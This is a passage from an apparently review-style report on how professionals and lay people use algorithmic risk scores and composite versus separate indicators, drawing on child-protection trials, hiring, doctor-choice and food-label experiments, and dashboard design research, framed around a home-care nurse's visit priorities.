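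These recordings come from the tool's early months in one county, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. The larger trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, found a similarly modest effect. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became a little shorter. They also report that the trial could not detect effects on children because of disruption from COVID-19 and the method of randomization. The trial assigned the score to teams by day, so a family reported twice could be in the treatment group one month and the control group the next.

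The two Colorado studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both counties, teams looked at the score, but their decisions didn't follow it. Eiermann and colleagues conclude that such tools will often have little impact. Grimon and Mills, who could track the children through hospital records, found that outcomes improved even though decisions did not line up with scores. Counting how often a score reverses a decision may therefore miss much of its effect. The counties also showed teams the score at different times. Douglas County told its teams to form an initial view first, so the score challenged a position they had already taken. In the other county, teams saw it before they began to deliberate.

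### Other agencies, other responses

Studies of other agencies show professionals responding to scores in several ways. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a 14-month randomized trial of a score in Northampton County that covered 4,752 reports about children. Supervisors who saw the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened.

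Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found the opposite pattern in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see a 1-to-20 score in morning sessions but not in the afternoon, and the researchers compared how decisions changed in each. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of the remaining cases down a less intrusive track. Their handling of high-risk cases did not change, and the effects were small and faded with time. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial and so has an interest in such tools doing well, but these results are not especially favorable to them.

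*Routinized Deference* (2025) gives a more worrying account. It uses national records from 2010 to 2023 to compare agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms. The number of investigations did not rise, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper attributes this to workers under time pressure defaulting to the algorithm and spending their effort checking its output instead of analysing cases. But national records don't show how workers reached their decisions, and this explanation conflicts with the Douglas County transcripts, in which caseworkers spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and rarely deferred.

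None of these field studies settles the question Green and Chen asked. They did not collect the workers' own estimates of risk, so they cannot show whether supervisors in Northampton County placed more children in foster care because they judged the risk more accurately or because they had begun to give it more weight. The field evidence makes it unlikely that a visible score always overwhelms other considerations, but the studies could have missed a moderate shift in priorities.

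### What could reconcile the findings

The online participants and the social workers differed in so many ways that several explanations fit, and researchers have tested few of them directly.

| Possible explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Professionals resist a score better than lay people | No direct comparison on the same task |
| Experienced workers rely on a score less than new ones | One observational study supports this |
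| Teams correct individuals | Weak comparison of larger and smaller teams; none with people working alone |
| Workers know things that the model leaves out | Indirect support from complex cases |
| Limited capacity prevents a general rise in caution | Not tested |
| Seeing the score before deliberating helps | Not tested |

Green and Chen acknowledge that their participants were not experts, but argue that expertise does not guarantee protection. They cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as lay people, and financial professionals were more prone than lay people to loss aversion. Experience may still affect how closely people follow a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before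 the tool was introduced. Senior workers were also far more likely to call for an investigation, after allowing for the score and other features of the case. Experience itself may not explain these differences, since people who stay in such a job for years may differ from those who leave. But the study suggests that a score could gain influence at an agency with high staff turnover even if the software stays the same.

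Working in teams may keep people from relying too heavily on a score, because one member can object when another does so. Grimon and Mills compared days with larger and smaller teams. Fairness improved more on some measures when teams were larger, but there was no statistically detectable difference in the reduction of harm. Team size was not randomly assigned, and teams made every decision in the trial, so it cannot show how teams compare with individuals.

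The most important difference may be what else the user knows. Apart from the defendant's race and gender in the bail setting, Green and Chen's participants saw almost nothing that the model had not already used. They had little reason to depart from the score except their own values. The social workers had the caller's allegation and knew that the model did not. Grimon and Mills found that the benefits came almost entirely from complex cases, such as those where the notes mentioned uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. That fits the explanation, but no trial has varied what workers knew while keeping the score the same.

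Another difference is that the online participants could refuse as many loans as they liked, so extra caution had no downside for them. A county with a fixed number of investigators can't respond to a worrying score by investigating everyone. Similarly, the nurse can make only two visits, so a fall score could change which patients she visits but not how many.

Like the social workers, she also has information that the model lacks, because she can read the discharge letter and look in the fridge. Unlike them, she decides alone, and no colleague asks why she has moved a patient up the list. An agency that gives her a single score could at least have her follow the order used in Grimon and Mills's trial, reading the referral first, then opening the score, and then choosing. Nobody has shown that this order works better than the one in Douglas County, but it would be easy to try.

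## Comparing one score with several indicators in experiments

The child-protection trials compared teams that saw a score with teams that did not. No team saw the same information split into separate indicators, so the trials can't show whether the nurse would choose better from one figure or from three. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign some people to see a summary and others to see its parts. They have run such experiments with student recruiters, people choosing a doctor and supermarket shoppers. Few involve AI, and several of the results depend on how the researchers decided which answers were correct.

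### A hiring dashboard with planted errors

The experiment closest to AI decision support concerns recruitment. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people in Graz, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. Only ten had any human resources experience. Each chose five of ten applicants for a job as head of marketing, then five of ten for a job running a psychosocial facility, with at most ten minutes per task.

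A dashboard rated the applicants. Its first screen listed all ten, with a few keywords from their CVs. Some participants saw one matching score for each applicant, as a percentage. The others saw three ratings for each applicant, each out of five, for education, abilities and personality. Both groups could click through to the same screens, which showed each applicant's background, charts of how well they met the requirements, and a chatbot interview about their personality.

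Kupfer and colleagues planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

| Result | One matching score | Three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first screen, first task | 106 seconds | 181 seconds |
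| Time on the first screen, second task | 63 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Correct applicants out of five, first task | 4.17 | 4.28 |
| Correct applicants out of five, second task | 4.26 | 4.43 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in time were statistically significant. People who saw three ratings looked at the first screen for longer, but they did not open more pages, click more or spend more time on the later screens. They chose slightly more of the right applicants, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With about 46 people in each group, the results are consistent with anything from a fifth of a correct applicant fewer to almost half of one more, on average, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

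The design also gave the three ratings little chance to help. Software that misreads a CV can get the education rating wrong as easily as the total, and splitting the total doesn't reveal the mistake. The dashboard was right about seven applicants in ten. Someone who took its top five would presumably have got at least three right, which left little room for either display to do better.

Kupfer and colleagues varied the instructions separately from the display. One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check the dashboard's assessment. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their choices.

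Participants who were warned about errors checked some information more. In the first task, they opened 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading the chatbot interviews, compared with 15. Four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly between these two groups, and three of them concerned the interviews. But the warned group did not choose better applicants. They made 4.39 correct choices on average in both tasks, while the group with basic instructions made 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. The warned group still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. An agency that warns its staff should therefore not take their greater confidence as a sign that they are catching more errors. The message about responsibility had no clear effect on checking or choices.

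Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing less aggregated data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. Their results don't support that advice, because the less aggregated display changed only how long people looked at the first screen. They also report that people who checked more chose better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.49 for use of the applicants' pages. That could mean checking helps, or that careful people check more and choose better. The warning is a better test of whether checking helps, because people were randomly assigned to receive it. It increased some kinds of checking but produced no detectable gain in correct choices.

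### Newer experiments on AI advice

Experiments from 2026 have varied other features of AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical-care doctors were given a recommended treatment, options to consider or options to avoid. These kinds of advice differ in how much of the decision the tool makes, but none breaks a score into its parts. Each doctor judged four cases, one of them without advice, and the researchers simulated how good the decisions would have been if doctors had always followed the AI. These two comparisons, which the hiring experiment lacked, can show whether the tool improves on unaided users and whether users add anything to the tool's advice.

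*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from several AI systems during 50 prediction tasks and measured accuracy, reliance and changes in confidence. These systems all answered the same question, whereas the nurse's three ratings each answer a different one. If two systems predict a fall and one does not, the user can count how many agree. The nurse can't do this with a 90 for falls and a 10 for medication errors, because those ratings don't contradict each other.

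*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes an experiment that gives doctors the same prediction either as a single risk figure or together with a group of similar past patients and their outcomes. It predicts that doctors shown the similar patients would be more confident and would make better choices about when to refer or escalate a case. It also specifies what would refute this, such as no improvement in confidence or decision quality. But the paper leaves the experiment for other researchers to run.

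Research on ordinary dashboards for clinicians doesn't fill the gap. *Impact of visualising healthcare quality performance*, a systematic review, covers nine studies of dashboards and three of scorecards. Ten compared the display with usual care or no intervention, and two compared it with education for clinicians. These comparisons can show whether a display is better than none, but not whether one figure is better than several. A planned trial described in *Evaluation of different landing pages on behavioural engagement with the CARA dashboard* will randomly assign general practices to see either a full dashboard or one key message first. All the practices will then have the same dashboard, so the trial will test the order of the information, not how far to combine it.

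### Choosing a doctor from three scores or twelve

An experiment in the United States compared showing people a summary, its components or both. In 2015, 550 members of an internet panel used SelectMD, a realistic website with information on 12 fictional doctors, and chose the one who would best meet their own health needs. The site rated the doctors from one to five stars on patient experience, clinical quality and safety. All participants could read the same patient comments.

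People were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first saw three summary ratings for each doctor, one per category. The second saw the 12 underlying ratings, such as how well the doctor communicated and how easily patients could get appointments. The third saw all 15. Even the summary version was not a single score, because its users had to weigh three categories against one another. For the nurse, the summary version would be ratings for falls, medication and nutrition, and the detailed version would be a dozen figures on balance, eyesight, missed doses, weight and so on.

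| Result | 3 summaries | 12 components | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on the website, such as clicks | 10.5 | 14.9 | 19.2 |
| Chose a doctor who was clearly worse than another | 23.4% | 36.3% | 25.6% |
| Choice did not match the person's stated priorities | 45.6% | 51.2% | 47.5% |

A doctor counted as clearly worse if another doctor was at least as good in all three categories and better in at least one. People who saw only the 12 components did more on the site but chose a clearly worse doctor more often. Adding the components to the summaries increased activity without detectable harm.

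The last row is weaker evidence. The study counted a mismatch when people said a category mattered a lot but chose a doctor with fewer than five stars in it. The researchers report the differences as significant, but they are only four to six points, and with about 180 people per group they would be within the range of chance if each person counted once. A mismatch can also be sensible. Someone who cares a lot about both safety and communication may accept four stars for safety to get a doctor who listens.

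Summaries helped somewhat more among people who had a long-term condition or had been treated for a serious illness. The researchers suggest that poor health may leave people with less capacity for detail, but couldn't test this. All the choices were hypothetical, though people spent an average of more than six minutes on them.

### Food labels: one letter or several colours

The largest head-to-head experiments concern labels on the front of food packages. Nutri-Score, a composite score that France adopted in 2017, combines a food's good and bad nutrients into one letter, from a green A to a red E. Multiple Traffic Lights, a small dashboard from the United Kingdom, shows energy, fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt separately and colours the nutrients green, amber or red.

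In *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers*, Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2020) tested five labels on 12,391 people in 12 European countries. Participants saw three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals from an invented brand. For each set, they chose the product they would be most likely to buy, then ranked the three by nutritional quality. They then repeated both tasks with one of the five labels, chosen at random, on every package.

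The researchers measured how much people improved and compared each label with Reference Intakes, which gives only numbers. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means that the odds of a larger improvement were twice as high as with Reference Intakes.

| Label | What it shows | Odds ratio for ranking foods correctly | Odds ratio for choosing healthier foods | Share who recalled seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
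| Nutri-Score | One coloured letter | 3.2 | 1.4 | 66% |
| Multiple Traffic Lights | A colour for each nutrient | 1.7 | 1.2 | 69% |
| Health Star Rating | Stars for overall quality, plus nutrient amounts | 1.3 | No clear difference | 50% |
| Warning symbols | A black mark for each excess | 1.2 | No clear difference | 43% |
| Reference Intakes | Amounts and percentages | 1 | 1 | 68% |

Nutri-Score did much better in the ranking task, but the differences in what people said they would buy were much smaller. Between 8% and 11% of the people who saw Nutri-Score switched to a healthier product, depending on the food. In separate analyses of each country, its advantage in choices was statistically significant only in France.

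The table also shows that a summary doesn't guarantee success. The Health Star Rating provides one along with the separate amounts, yet it did worse than the traffic lights. It has no colour coding, and only half the people who saw it remembered it. Nutri-Score differs from the other labels in colour and shape as well as in merging the nutrients into one score. No two labels in the experiment differ only in whether they merge the nutrients.

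*Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018), from an earlier part of the same project, found the same order among 12,015 people in 12 countries, six of them outside Europe. The two studies are not independent, because about 6,000 people from the six European countries appear in both. In the 2018 study, among people who remembered seeing their label, the odds ratio was 3.6 for Nutri-Score and between 1.8 and 2.0 for the traffic lights, stars and warnings. This suggests that much of the difference among those three labels came from whether people noticed them, though people who remember a label may differ from those who don't.

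### Real purchases

Finkelstein, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared the two labels in a randomized controlled trial where people shopped for groceries instead of ranking pizzas on a screen. They built an online grocery store in Singapore with over 4,000 products. Participants shopped there once a week for three weeks, spending 50 to 100 dollars each time. They saw no front labels one week, traffic lights another week and Nutri-Score another, in random order. Each shopping trip had up to a one-in-three chance of becoming a real order that the participant had to pay for, which gave people a reason to choose what they wanted to eat. The analysis covers 147 people.

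| Change compared with no label | Nutri-Score | Multiple Traffic Lights |
|---|---|---|
| Diet index (0 to 90; 41.8 without labels) | +1.09 | +1.16 |
| Average Nutri-Score of the basket (1 to 5; 3.41 without labels) | +0.33 | +0.02 |
| Calories per serving (128 without labels) | No significant change | −20 |

The diet index measures eating patterns that predict chronic disease, including vegetables, whole grains, sugary drinks and processed meat. Both labels improved it by a similar amount, but the margin of error on the difference between them is about as large as the improvement, so one label could be noticeably better than the other. Nutri-Score did much better on its own scale. Only the traffic lights significantly reduced calories per serving compared with no label, by about 15%, and they also reduced fat per serving. But Finkelstein and colleagues note that the two labels did not differ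 significantly from each other on these measures, so the trial does not show whether the traffic lights cut calories more than Nutri-Score does.

In the largest trial, *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products in 40 ordinary French supermarkets and used another 20 for comparison. They tested four labels, each in ten stores, for ten weeks in 2016. Two labels gave a summary (Nutri-Score and its rival SENS), and two gave separate figures for each nutrient, one with traffic-light colours and one without.

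Nutri-Score performed best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of foods in each category by 14% but did not change purchases of the rest, and it improved the average nutritional quality of the labelled foods people bought by 2.5%. Across the labels, effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. The researchers caution that rival teams designed the labels independently, so the trial can't show which feature made one better than another.

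Other research on food labels has mixed results. A meta-analysis by Ikonen and colleagues found that labels for separate nutrients had a stronger effect on choosing healthier food than summary labels, though both effects were very small (correlations of 0.079 and 0.023, respectively). In a laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues, people shopped from a catalogue of 290 products. Of the five labels tested, Nutri-Score ranked first and SENS, also a summary label, ranked last. The safest conclusion is that Nutri-Score is a good label, not that summary labels in general are better than separate indicators.

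### What counts as the right answer

Part of Nutri-Score's lead comes from how researchers marked the answers. In the ranking experiments, an answer was correct if people put the three products in the "expected order" of overall nutritional quality. Egnell and colleagues define objective understanding as the ability to interpret a label as its designers intended. Someone who sees the letters A, C and E only has to put them in alphabetical order, while someone who sees traffic lights has to decide how to weigh sugar against salt and is marked wrong unless the result matches the expected order.

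The researchers did limit this problem by choosing products with clearly different nutritional quality and keeping the expected order the same whichever label people saw. As a result, the test left out difficult cases, such as a cereal high in sugar and another high in salt, which are like Patients A and B. An experiment without such pairs can't show what people lose when one letter hides the difference.

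In the caseload of six, the choice of weights changes which visits a researcher would mark as correct. Suppose that the nurse has two visits to make and that the researcher marks her choices against a weighted total. Equal weights put E and F at the top, while weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 put E and A there.

| What the nurse sees | Patients she visits | Mark if the researcher uses equal weights | Mark if the researcher uses 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
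|---|---|---|---|
| A total with equal weights | E and F | 2 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |
| Three ratings, with falls counting for half in her own judgment | E and A | 1 out of 2 | 2 out of 2 |

When a researcher marks nurses' answers against a total score, a nurse who sees that total will get full marks by reading it off the screen. A nurse who sees three ratings instead can lose marks by applying her weights inconsistently, which is an error, but also by weighting the ratings differently from the researcher, which is a disagreement.

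The same check can be made on every experiment above.

| Experiment | Standard for a good choice | Display that the standard favours |
|---|---|---|
| Kupfer and colleagues | Five applicants whom the researchers designed to be better suited | Neither |
| Doctor website | Avoiding a doctor who is worse on the category ratings | Summaries, to some extent |
| Egnell and colleagues | The expected order of overall quality | Nutri-Score |
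| Finkelstein and colleagues, average Nutri-Score | The letters on the label | Nutri-Score |
| Finkelstein and colleagues, calories | Calories per serving | Traffic lights, which show calories |
| Finkelstein and colleagues, diet index | A separate measure of healthy eating | Neither |
| Dubois and colleagues | The British nutrient score from which Nutri-Score was adapted | Nutri-Score |

The experiments found no significant difference between summary and separate indicators when the standard for judging performance favoured neither display. Only two small studies support that pattern, but designers should remember it when they see evidence that users "perform better" with a composite.

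Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that the average Nutri-Score is biased towards the Nutri-Score label. They also changed the formula for drinks, because the original would have given 87% of the drinks in their store a D or an E. The version they used relies more on sugar and calories and spreads the grades more widely. With this version, the gain on the Nutri-Score scale was larger for drinks (0.72) than for foods (0.21). Because researchers can change the scale to make the label more useful, it is a poor measure of whether the label works. The scale does have some value beyond the label, since baskets with better grades also did better on the diet index.

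The doctor website study has a milder version of the problem. It defined a clearly worse doctor by the three category ratings, which participants shown only the 12 components did not see. One of these participants might have chosen a doctor for excellent communication, and the choice would still have counted as a mistake if the doctor's average for patient experience was no better than another's. But this standard has the advantage of needing no weights for the three categories.

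### When the measure becomes the goal

A summary can also change what people are trying to achieve. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for the tendency to treat a measure as the goal it stands for. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers receives a monthly survey score and begins trying to raise the score instead. She may ask only happy customers to fill in the survey, which raises the score without making customers more satisfied.

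Surrogation differs from automation bias because a person who surrogates may know the measure's faults and still pursue it. It also differs from the change of priorities that Green and Chen looked for, because people who surrogate lose sight of the aim behind the measure rather than giving that aim more weight.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that surrogation weakens when managers are paid on several measures of a goal instead of one. Plausibly, people who see several imperfect measures are more likely to remember that none of them is the goal. If the survey score rises while repeat purchases and complaints get worse, the manager has to think about what satisfaction means, which a single score would not require.

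The finding applies most directly when an employer judges staff by the tool's figures. Suppose the nurse's agency rates her on how far her patients' overall need scores fall. She can lower a score quickly by tidying a pillbox, while an hour with a lonely patient who has stopped cooking may not change it for months. Rating her separately on falls, missed doses and weight would make it harder to hide neglect of one behind progress on another, but needs without a figure, such as loneliness, would still get less attention.

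The experiments on displays don't show whether surrogation occurs when nobody's pay depends on the score. In Singapore, shoppers who saw Nutri-Score bought foods with better letters but did not improve the separate diet index more than shoppers who saw traffic lights. This result would appear if shoppers had begun to shop for good letters, but also if they had used the information on the package and cared about their diet throughout.

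### From shoppers and students to nurses

The most useful result for professionals is that people who face many figures fail to notice when one option is clearly worse than another. The SelectMD participants did this more often with 12 ratings than with three, and software can prevent it without anyone choosing weights. In the nurse's caseload of six, six of the 15 pairs contain one patient who is at least as badly off as the other on all three ratings and worse off on at least one. E therefore comes before B, and everyone comes before H. The tool can set the order of those pairs and leave the other nine to the agency's weights or the nurse's judgment. An agency could also count how often its nurses visit B before E without a reason, since that is a mistake whatever the weights.

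A single score would probably save nurses time too. Recruiters with one score spent 43 to 75 seconds less on the first screen for ten applicants, with no detectable loss in the quality of their choices. A similar saving would matter to a nurse with a long list, but it is less attractive if the score is often wrong and the extra minute would have let her notice.

The experiments provide much less evidence about errors. A food label is calculated from the contents of the package, so shoppers have little reason to doubt an A. A predicted fall rating can be wrong for a particular patient because a record is out of date or the model's training data included no similar case. Only Kupfer and colleagues planted such errors, and their separate ratings did not reveal them. A fair test of separate indicators would need errors that one display reveals and the other hides. For example, Patient A's medication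 rating of 10 might appear with a note that nobody has updated the record since March, while the overall score of 40 carries no such warning.

The nurse's case also differs in whose preferences count. Shoppers and patients choose for themselves, so researchers can reasonably check whether the choice fits what the person said mattered. The nurse chooses between other people, and even if her choices match her own priorities perfectly, they may depart from her agency's, and a display that helps her follow her own values could make treatment across the agency less consistent.

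Expertise could change the results in either direction. Many shoppers have little idea whether 4 grams of saturated fat is a lot, which is one reason a letter grade helps them. An experienced nurse knows what a second fall in a month means, so she may get more from separate indicators than the participants did. In the research on hiring and admissions, however, experts with more information still combined it less well than a formula did. None of the display experiments compared novices with experts on the same task.

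Most participants also used each display only once or for a few minutes. Finkelstein and colleagues had one shopping trip per label, and the recruiters had two tasks. A nurse may open the same screen every morning for years, learn which ratings are usually wrong and stop reading the others. The supermarket trial lasted ten weeks, but it tracked purchases, not how individual shoppers learned to use the labels. Its effects were much smaller, which is a reason to expect a display to have less effect at work than in a laboratory, where nobody has to fit the choice around prices, habits or how far away a patient lives.

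## Arranging several indicators on a screen

An agency that shows its nurses several indicators must choose how many to show, in what order, what to compare them with, how to colour them, and whether to put an overall score beside them. Few experiments vary one of these choices at a time, and much of the other evidence comes from interviews about what people like. Interviews can show what a display lacks, but these preferences are often a poor guide to how well people will use it.

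### How many indicators

In conjoint analysis, market researchers ask people to choose between products described by their features. Guidelines for the method recommend showing at most about five to seven features per choice, according to *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025). That fits the doctor-website experiment, in which people did worse with 12 ratings than with three.

Users often ask for more information on one screen. When Dodds and colleagues offered staff a simple and a fuller version of the Sydney falls dashboard, many preferred the fuller one because they didn't have to open another window. "I'm sick of clicking boxes", said one family doctor. Staff suggested making room by cutting menus and details such as the facility's name. The researchers note that the usual advice against crowded dashboards includes no threshold for how much information is too much.

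The staff also explained which indicators they could do without. The recorded cause of most falls was "poor balance", which didn't help them tell residents apart, and one doctor usually already knew a resident's other illnesses. An indicator is worth showing if it varies between patients, the user doesn't already know it, and a different value would lead her to act differently. These criteria are better than a fixed limit on the number of indicators.

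Adding charts of the same figures can also overload a screen. Hoffenson, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Graphical features of interactive dashboards have little influence on engineering students*, asked undergraduates to design a catapult that threw as far as possible within limits on height, weight and cost. Each student used one of five dashboards that ran the same calculations but had different graphics. Students with the most feature-rich version rated their own performance higher than those with the sparsest, but their catapults were no better. If an agency asks nurses whether a richer screen helps them, they could therefore say yes even if it doesn't.

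*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a tool that draws a patient's predicted risk as a curve over successive visits and can overlay curves for test results such as haemoglobin. Sixteen clinicians who assessed kidney patients or pregnant women each judged five cases with the tool and five without. They rated the risk curve the most useful feature, at 83 out of 100. But four criticised the chart when it showed several indicators at once, with complaints such as "messy" and "overwhelming", and a senior nurse wanted the main curve enlarged. Clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with the tool. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians. It was 72.5% with the tool and 62.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

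Zhu and colleagues did not test a version without the overlaid curves, so they can't show that the overlay caused mistakes. *Resolving contentious hospital observation chart design decisions using a behavioural experimental approach* (Christofidis, 2015) tested this directly on hospital vital-sign charts. People detected abnormal readings better when blood pressure and heart rate had separate graphs than when the graphs overlapped, even if they preferred the overlap.

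### Order, groups and format

A plain table is a good default. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) describes two comparisons in which people decided faster and more accurately with tables than with other formats, and attributes this to the familiarity of tables. The advantage may be small. *EventColumn* (2026) cites research by Dimara and colleagues in which tables only slightly outperformed two kinds of plot for choices involving several attributes.

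The designer can keep the table's rows in a fixed order or put each patient's worst problem first. The tool Zhu and colleagues tested groups a patient's risk factors by type and sorts them by their influence on the prediction, which suits a doctor studying one person. The nurse is comparing people, and a fixed order helps her find matching figures. If A's list began with falls and F's with medication errors, she could easily compare A's 90 for falls with F's 85 for medication errors as if they measured the same thing.

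*Dashboard Vision* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 60 people who looked at dashboards for 45 seconds each. The layout changed where people looked, and layouts with a summary at the top and detail below held their attention better than others. But participants had no decision to make, so the study can't show whether the extra attention leads to better choices.

The best way to group figures can depend on what else is on the screen. Christofidis, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *Observation chart design features affect the detection of patient deterioration*, had 205 novices judge whether vital signs on a chart were normal. The charts had rows for early-warning scores, either grouped or kept apart. Novices responded faster with grouped rows when the chart showed no scores, and faster with separate rows when it did. A team that tests a layout before adding the scores could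 choose the slower one.

### Reference values, colours and cut-offs

People neglect figures they can't judge, so each indicator needs a reference value. This can be the usual range among similar patients, the patient's own earlier values or a target.

- The usual range shows whether a patient stands out, but it can make a common problem look acceptable. If most of the agency's patients eat badly, a nutrition rating of 40 will look normal.
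- Earlier values show change. In *Leveraging Qualitative Insights for Dashboard Development to Address Perinatal Health Inequalities*, some maternity staff asked for control charts, which plot a figure over time, because red, amber and green ratings lacked depth.
- A target shows whether the user should act, but somebody has to justify it.

Comparisons between organisations also need to adjust for size. Participants in Dodds and colleagues' study wanted fall rates instead of counts, since a large nursing home will have more falls than a small one giving the same care.

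Other maternity staff in the same interviews wanted traffic-light colours, and experimental evidence supports using colour. In the 2016 chart experiment, novices responded faster when colours on the chart marked abnormal zones than when they had to consult a separate scoring table. They were also faster with dots drawn on a graph than with written numbers. Both features also reduced errors when the chart showed no scores. Subtle shading may not be enough. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, developed FairAware, a dashboard that lets recruiters and job seekers check whether job-matching software disadvantages particular groups. In a pilot, users overlooked the bars that marked how serious a value was, so the team added traffic-light backgrounds.

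Colour-coding an indicator requires cut-offs, which designers often set for convenience. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a scheme for rating hazards that puts every total up to 6 in the lowest class and then gives 7, 8, 9 and 10 a class each. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), on risk tools in criminal justice, notes little evidence that risk categories lead to better-informed decisions. Agencies often adjust scores until each category contains about the share of people the agency expected.

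A sounder rule is to change the colour only where the recommended action changes, as the red score does on the NEWS2 chart. Otherwise, nurses may face a screen full of amber that requires no action, or argue about a patient who turned red after a one-point rise. Printing the number inside the coloured cell helps with the second problem. Colour can also replace pop-up alerts, which Dodds and colleagues' participants strongly disliked. They preferred a summary page or a change of colour on the resident's profile.

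### An overall score beside the indicators

FairAware shows an overall fairness score next to the four measures that produce it. Verheyden and colleagues tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that the software treated worst on a characteristic of their choice, such as age, while 14 gave a wrong answer and 14 gave an unclear one. Yet the median score on a test of how the measures worked was only 43%. Time spent on the task predicted who found the right group, but the test score did not.

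An overall score probably helps people find the extreme case without helping them understand it. A nurse might see that E is at the top of her list but be unable to explain to B's daughter why B has to wait. Feeling that she understood the ranking would not mean that she did, because participants' sense of understanding was more closely related to their familiarity with fairness measures (a correlation of 0.51) than to their test results (0.26). The study had no version without the overall score, so it can't show how much of this came from the score. Even with only four measures, 22 participants reported feeling overwhelmed.

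If the screen shows a total, the software should calculate it so that users don't have to work through the steps. Christofidis found that people calculated early-warning totals less accurately when the chart made them write down interim results.

### Drill-down

A drill-down display opens with a summary and lets the user open the indicators beneath it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends it for public reports on doctors and health plans. According to AHRQ's *Let Consumers Drill Down to Components of Roll-Up Scores*, a composite rarely has more than four or five parts, so a site can open all of them at once. A broader summary score may have many more, so the first layer should offer a few categories and the next should give the details within each. By that guidance, the nurse's three ratings need only one layer.

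People may disagree about who should see the indicators beneath a composite score. Martirosyan, Markhorst and colleagues (2012), in *A pilot qualitative study to explore stakeholder opinions regarding prescribing quality indicators*, interviewed 16 people from Dutch organisations about measures of how well doctors prescribe for diabetes. Everyone found a composite useful as a starting point. Health professionals wanted a score that "folds out" into its parts for their own reviews, but they wanted to report only the composite to outsiders. Insurers, the health inspectorate and patient representatives wanted both the composite and its parts.

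The professionals feared that outsiders would misread the individual indicators. One diabetes specialist complained that officials see an 80% rate for prescribing metformin, a standard diabetes drug, and expect 100%, although some patients can't tolerate it or refuse it. Hiding the detail protects doctors from that mistake, but it also hides poor prescribing. A better solution is to record the reason for each exception. The insurers and inspectors also said this would help them judge fairly. If the nurse's manager can see her individual choices, the manager should also see her recorded reasons for overriding the order.

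The main weakness of drill-down is that people often don't use it. Some of the staff in Sydney wanted it but said they would rarely have time to use it. *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards as audit and feedback tools in primary care*, a systematic review, cites a trial in which only 28% of clinicians ever opened the dashboard. Only ten of FairAware's 70 users opened its page on causes for the task it was built for. Among the 12 clinicians whose screens Zhu and colleagues recorded, senior staff inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors, though there were only three juniors. Less experienced users may therefore see only the first screen.

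Anything that could change the decision should be on the first screen. Later screens can hold the records behind a rating, for users who doubt it. Designers can also save users from searching for important details. For example, the requirements in *Development and Usability of a Dashboard for Quality Monitoring and Resident-Centered Care* include a page for each nursing-home resident that clearly marks which indicators have been triggered.

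### Weights that the user can change

*From Information to Choice* (Oral, Chawla and colleagues, 2023) reviews visualisation tools meant to support decisions. Most displayed the options and the criteria, but few let users express how much each criterion mattered to them. Those that did usually provided sliders, and the ranking changed as users moved them.

Sliders help some people and confuse others. FairAware's users could change the weight of each measure and see the overall score change. Fourteen people named the page with these sliders among the most helpful, often because it made the weighting clear, and 11 named it among the least helpful, generally because they didn't yet understand the measures. A few sliders may be enough. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people reordered their social media feeds by adjusting up to 19 values. An early test suggested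 that people's ability to recognise the effect levelled off after a few sliders, so the main experiment, with 250 people, compared one to five sliders with all 19.

Sliders on the nurse's daily screen would let each nurse change the agency's common weights, and a nurse who had already decided to visit B could move the sliders until B came first. Sliders fit better on a separate screen for the people who set the weights, or in a conversation with a patient about their own treatment.

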